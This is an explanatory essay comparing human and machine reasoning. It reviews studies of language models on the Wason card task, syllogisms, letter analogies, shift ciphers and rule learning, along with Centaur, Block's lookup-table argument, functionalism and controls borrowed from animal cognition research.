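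The similarity justifies using these networks as simplified models. It also supports the claim that a sequence of filtering and pooling steps is enough to recognise many objects, since the networks do it. It does not justify matching a network's parts with the brain's one by one. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes a similar point about deep networks in general, comparing them to a physics model that treats a liquid as particles moving on a grid. The model reproduces large-scale flow, but that is not evidence that water contains a grid.

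The philosopher Cameron Buckner claims more specifically that convolutional networks explain one human faculty, abstraction. Empiricists such as John Locke held that people form general ideas from experience, but never explained well how they do it. A chair looks very different from the front and from behind, yet the mind has to treat both views as the same kind of thing. According to the University of Houston, where Buckner taught, he believes that these networks show for the first time how this works. They learn to discount what he calls nuisance variation, such as changes in size, position and angle. The pooled edge detector is a simple example, since its output no longer depends on where the edge is.

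Limiting the claim to abstraction makes it much more plausible than saying that networks see or think as people do. The networks are good evidence that abstraction can arise from experience through simple repeated steps. This counters the objection that empiricism needs some unexplained power of the mind. Whether people abstract by the same steps is a harder question. Abstracting means ignoring some differences and keeping others, and the evidence from metamers shows that the networks' late layers ignore differences that turn a recognisable object into noise for a person.

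## Language models given tests of human reasoning

The layout of language models isn't copied from the visual cortex, so the argument that they reason as people do relies mainly on their behaviour. Researchers often support it with tests that psychologists designed to bring out mistakes, because making the same mistakes as people is better evidence of following the same steps than giving the same right answers.

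### Cards and syllogisms

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3, although nothing behind the 3 could break it. When the rule is instead that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", far more people choose correctly ("beer" and "16"), although the logic is the same.

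Content also affects how people judge syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. "All dogs need water and poodles need water, so poodles are dogs" has the same invalid form as "All dogs need water and cats need water, so cats are dogs", but people are more likely to accept the first because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this belief bias.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new versions of both tests to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. On the card task, people and three of the models did clearly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the other two models showed a weaker effect. Syllogisms that people often got wrong also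 tended to be hard for the models, and the models were less confident about those that people took longer to answer.

On the card task, the models' errors matched people's less well. Both people and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than that, but the models generally did. People typically erred by picking the two cards that the rule mentions, such as D and 3. The models made this mistake less often, but more often picked a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as F. These patterns depended on how the researchers converted the models' probabilities into answers, and with another method some of the errors looked more human.

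Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the effect of content. The models may have copied mistakes from text that people wrote, or they may have learned, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually right, because most of the statements they encounter are true. Only the second would mean that models and people acquire the bias in a similar way. As with predictions of brain activity, models may match people without sharing a mechanism. This possibility is a particular problem for language models because their training rewards them for imitating what people write.

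### Newer models and superhuman scores

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models with public weights on the card task. Half of the 160 problems had rules about what people must or must not do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood. The other half had arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. The models could choose any number of cards but had to pick exactly the right set.

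| Model | Rules about conduct | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |

All nine models did better on rules about conduct than on arbitrary rules, as people do. But fewer than 10% of people solve the standard version of the task, which uses an arbitrary rule, so the best models do far better than people on both kinds of rule.

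Abe and colleagues also tested why the models made errors. Someone who picks D and 3 may be looking for cases that confirm the rule, or may just be picking the cards it mentions. Adding a "not" separates the two explanations. If the rule is that a card with a D does *not* have a 3, then D and 3 is the right answer, and people still choose it, which suggests that they match words. The models' errors also fitted word-matching better than a search for confirmation, except in the four models trained to reason at length. When these four wrongly picked a card that could not break an arbitrary rule, it was more often one the rule did not mention. Such choices were fairly rare, as Abe and colleagues point out, but they account for much of what these models got wrong, and they run against the human pattern.

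Belief bias has almost disappeared in the strongest models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured the bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when the two conflict. The four best models had a bias of less than two percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of the arguments correctly. Weaker models had biases of up to 47 points.

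The high belief-bias figures are less reliable than the low ones. Half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. A program that answered "invalid" every time without reading the problem would therefore be right on 64 of the 82 cases where logic and belief agree and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict. That would give it a belief bias of 52 points. The model with the 47-point bias accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its score probably comes from a habit of answering "invalid". The best models did not have this habit, so their low scores are good evidence that belief hardly affected them.

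Recent studies suggest that newer models still have biases, but often not the human ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured whether models shift their answers in the same direction as people, and found that on average every model shifted the opposite way, however much reasoning it was allowed. The exception was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. But *DERELAB* (2026), which tested how models revise their beliefs when they receive conflicting evidence, found a bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

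A language model that does better than people on a reasoning test also departs from human reasoning. According to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect at predicting where someone will look for an object that has moved without their knowledge. Adults who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the other person will look there, but GPT-5 never made this error.

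A model that outscores people could still be following the same steps they do, without their lapses. In Lampinen and colleagues' card task, people who took longer were more accurate, and someone with unlimited patience might get everything right by an ordinary method. But researchers can't compare a system's errors with people's if it makes none, so they need another way to find out which steps it takes.

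### Analogies in a rearranged alphabet

In another test, people complete analogies between strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

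Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on having seen the alphabet so often. Damian Hodel and Jevin West made this objection in *Response* (2023), using a made-up alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compared people and models on a larger set of altered problems. If e and m trade places, for example, m follows d and e follows l. If a b c d then becomes a b c m, i j k l should become i j k e. A solver using the usual alphabet would answer i j k m.

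As Lewis and Mitchell rearranged more letters of the alphabet, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less accurate on the simplest problems, while people's accuracy stayed roughly constant. Across all the alphabets, including some made of symbols, people got 75% of these problems right and GPT-4 got 45%. Both did badly on the hardest problems, where people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

They also altered a puzzle that Webb and colleagues had invented, in which the solver fills in a missing cell in a grid. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. In the original version, the blank was always in the last cell.

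| | Blank in the last cell | Blank elsewhere | Symbols in place of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 beat people on the original grids and on those with symbols, but lost much of its accuracy when the blank was not in the last cell. A person who has worked out the pattern can fill in any cell. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer is also the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict.

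In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the rearranged alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to find the positions without being told to, and then did about as well as people. Of its errors, 46% followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

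The reply is mostly convincing for the alphabet problems, but Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet, so the models had at least part of the skill that Webb and colleagues say they lacked. Difficulty with counting also doesn't obviously explain the grid results, since GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked. Webb and colleagues accept that people don't solve such problems by running code, so their result is stronger evidence that the models share an ability with people than that they use the same method.

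The model versions in this dispute date from late 2022 to early 2024, and in Lewis and Mitchell's tests they answered without writing out any reasoning. Models that work through a list step by step may no longer have the weakness. If so, a new test would need other problems on which a person and a text predictor should differ.

### Answers that drift towards the likely

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues looked for such problems by starting from what language models learn to do. They expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and this was true of GPT-4 when it counted letters.

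A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". It is a good test because the steps for decoding a message are the same whether or not the message makes sense. When the correct answer contained an unexpected word, such as "thanking" where a reader would expect "thinking", models sometimes wrote the expected word. When they went badly wrong, they often produced a well-known saying or quotation. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) adds that some shifts are more common online than others. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, for instance, so models have seen it more often. The paper found that likelihood and memorisation both affected the models' answers, but also found signs that the models do reason through the steps.

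Training language models to reason made their accuracy depend less on how likely the correct answer was, but did not remove the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. The model decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answer was most likely and 47% when it was least likely, and it tended to use more text to reach unlikely answers.

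People also read what they expect to see, which is why they miss misprints. But someone decoding a message letter by letter on paper should not find an odd sentence nearly so much harder than a familiar one. The errors therefore suggest that o1 did not just apply the cipher as a careful person would. Newer models may do better, as o1 is now two years old.

### Learning what "wudsy" means

The best evidence that people and language models learn rules alike comes from a task in which participants learn what an invented word, "wudsy", means. In each of 25 rounds, a participant sees a few shapes that differ in size, colour and form, guesses which are "wudsy", and then learns the right answers. By the end, the participant may have worked out that "wudsy" means, for example, "blue or small, but not both". In 2016 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues collected people's answers for 112 such rules.

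The leading explanation of these answers was a symbolic model, which builds rules from concepts such as "and", "or" and "not". It gives each rule a starting probability, usually higher for short rules, and lowers the probability of rules that fit the examples badly. Suppose it starts with 0.4 for "blue", 0.4 for "circle" and 0.2 for "blue and circle", and is then shown that a blue circle is wudsy and a green circle is not. If it allows for no mistakes, the green circle rules out "circle" and leaves "blue" twice as likely as "blue and circle". The model therefore gives a probability of two thirds that a blue triangle is wudsy. This prediction fits well if about two thirds of people say yes to the triangle.

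In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave the task to language models in words. Without any special training, Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, labelled 84% of the shapes correctly in the last quarter of the task, almost exactly the human average. The researchers then trained it further on some of the human answers, since the symbolic model's settings had also been fitted to people. On new sequences of shapes, its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how many people called each shape wudsy. For most rules, it fitted people's answers better than the symbolic model did. Gemma often made errors at the same points as people, after an example that contradicted the most promising rule so far.

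For comparison, they trained another copy on the correct labels. It became more accurate, getting 93% right in the last quarter, but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers. A model can therefore learn the rules well without learning them the way people do.

Training on human answers also helped with 20 rules that the researchers had held back, so the model had not just memorised how people respond to each rule. But the held-back rules combined concepts that appeared in the training rules. The extra training made almost no difference on a rule about which colour was in the majority, a concept missing from the training set. The model also failed to learn "same colour as another object", which people do learn.

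Loo and colleagues argue that the language model may contain a new theory of human logic, not just another version of the symbolic theory. Part of their evidence comes from asking GPT-4 to state its rule after each set of shapes. Its labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time, but the rules tended to be long lists of cases. When the correct rule was "blue or green", GPT-4's final rule was "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle", which leaves out blue circles. The symbolic model found "not yellow", which is equivalent because there were only three colours. GPT-4 recovered none of the three exclusive-or rules shown in the paper.

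Nobody knows whether people use such lists too. When Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to describe their rules, the descriptions were much vaguer than the rules the participants seemed to follow. The better fit also came with far more freedom to match the data, because the extra training adjusted about 2% of Gemma's weights, or more than 100 million numbers. Testing on new sequences guards against simple memorisation but doesn't show which concepts the model uses or how it combines them. Loo and colleagues leave both questions open.

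### A model trained on millions of human choices

Centaur extends this approach to much of experimental psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *Centaur* (2024) as a foundation model of human cognition, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025. The model is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The data include more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, *Not Even Wrong*, 2025). Centaur predicted these choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for the individual tasks.

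Pirolli objects that this moves away from a theory of cognition towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the team toned down its original claim when the paper came out in *Nature*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether a model that reproduces people's choices shares the mechanisms behind them. The objection seems right when the goal is explanation. A psychologist who wants to know why people avoid risky bets learns little from a network with 70 billion weights that also avoids them, unless someone can recover the rule it learned.

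The version in *Nature* contains a partial answer. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts. Another language model proposed a strategy in plain words that might explain the choices. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy did not, since these were probably not random, and used them to revise the strategy. The revised strategy predicted the choices about as well as Centaur. Centaur was useful because it showed how much there was to explain. The strategy was the explanation, and nothing in the procedure required Centaur to use it.

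In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) describe what a comparison between models and people needs before it can support more than prediction. Researchers have to adapt the test without losing the contrasts that made it informative, and state how a model's output corresponds to a human measure, for instance whether a less probable word should mean a slower response. They then have to compare the two in detail, because a high average score can hide a failure on the few conditions that distinguish one theory from another. They also have to check whether other models, or the same model with parts removed, match people equally well. In the paper's view, a single model's success shows at most that such a model can produce the behaviour.

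### The lookup table and the functionalist reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no behavioural test of fixed length can prove that a system is intelligent. Only a finite number of things can be typed in an hour-long conversation, so in principle a team of programmers could list every possible opening remark and write a sensible reply to each. They could then list everything the other person might say next, write replies to that, and continue until the list covers the full hour. A machine that stores this list passes the test by finding the conversation so far and printing the next reply. Block thought that the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they wrote the list.

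Nobody could build Block's machine, which would need a stored list of every sensible conversation up to a given length. With 30 keys there are about 10¹⁴⁸ ways to type 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, because he was arguing that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. A real language model is far too small to hold such a list, so one that responds sensibly to a wide range of new questions must be using a more compact method. It could still combine memorised cases with heuristics, and a fixed test that resembles its training data may not reveal this.

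Functionalism gives an account of what else is needed. It defines a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. A belief that it is raining is whatever state typically results from seeing rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. Since any material will do if its parts play these roles, a functionalist can reject the objection that a language model can't reason because it is made of silicon. A functionalist can also agree with Block about the table, because its replies don't influence each other and so nothing in it plays the role of a belief.

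The functionalist reply allows that people and networks could reason the same way, but it doesn't show that any network does. Showing that would require finding how each is organised and comparing the two. The answer also depends on how detailed the descriptions are, as with the exclusive-or networks. "Combines the premises and checks the conclusion" might fit both a person and a model, while a more detailed description fits only one.

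### Controls from research on animals

Psychologists who study animals can't rely on a shared language or a similar upbringing, so they have had to develop ways to rule out simpler explanations. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, want AI researchers to adopt these methods. They accept that quite different systems can have cognition if their parts are arranged in the right way, and they warn against both overestimating and underestimating a system's cognition.

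Clever Hans is the standard example of an animal given too much credit for its abilities, but researchers can also give too little, as they did with dogs. In one test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, which suggested that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later studies found that the container distracted them, and several other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models that fail at sums with long numbers. The models receive the digits in irregular chunks and do much better when researchers reduce this problem. Webb and colleagues defended GPT-4 in a similar way, attributing its mistakes with analogies to trouble with counting.

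A control can also test whether a subject is using a specific simpler rule. In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli described a capuchin monkey that had learned to push food out of a clear tube without letting it drop into a trap in the middle. When they turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, the monkey went on avoiding it. This suggested that the monkey had learned a rule about which end to push from and did not understand the trap. But when Francisco Silva and colleagues gave adults a similar problem in 2005, the adults often avoided the harmless trap too. Failing a control therefore counts against an animal or a model only if people pass it. Lewis and Mitchell met this condition by giving people the altered analogies as well.

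### The evidence that would count most

Errors shared by humans and models would be strong evidence that they reason alike if the errors occurred on new tasks and could not have come from the training text. Belief bias is weaker evidence because the internet contains many bad arguments, as well as articles about belief bias. The shapes task is better because few people have written about what "wudsy" means. A stronger version of the task would use rules for which the competing theories predict different mistakes, and a model that was not trained on human answers.

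If people and a model find the same problems hard, that would be some evidence that they reason alike, even when the model makes no errors. Researchers can compare the time people take with the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) that the two correspond. Shah and colleagues caution that longer text doesn't necessarily mean more of the same kind of work, particularly since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. In the cipher tests, o1 wrote more when the answer was an unlikely sentence, although decoding it took no extra steps.

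Interventions would be more direct, because they test the intermediate steps. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used them on small models solving letter-string analogies. It paired problems that change the last letter to the next one in the alphabet with problems that change the first letter to the previous one, then copied activations between them to see where this changed the answer. The proposed circuit first turns the letters into abstract symbols, then continues the pattern of symbols, and finally turns the result back into letters. A symbolic theory would describe a person's solution in much the same way. But the models were much worse at some problems than at others. After two examples, one model got an unchanged letter right every time, but got the letter it had to change to the previous one right only 24% of the time.

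Similar work on syllogisms may be easier to compare with people. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes earlier research that found a circuit for syllogisms in language models, along with other parts of the network that carry beliefs about the world and interfere with the circuit. Some psychologists explain belief bias in people similarly, as a conflict between a quick judgement of whether the conclusion is true and slower work on the logic. Experimenters can't copy activations between people, but they can put people under time pressure, which increases belief bias. If weakening a model's logic circuit also increased its belief bias, on the same problems and to a similar degree, that would be much better evidence that models and people share reasoning steps than equal test scores would be.
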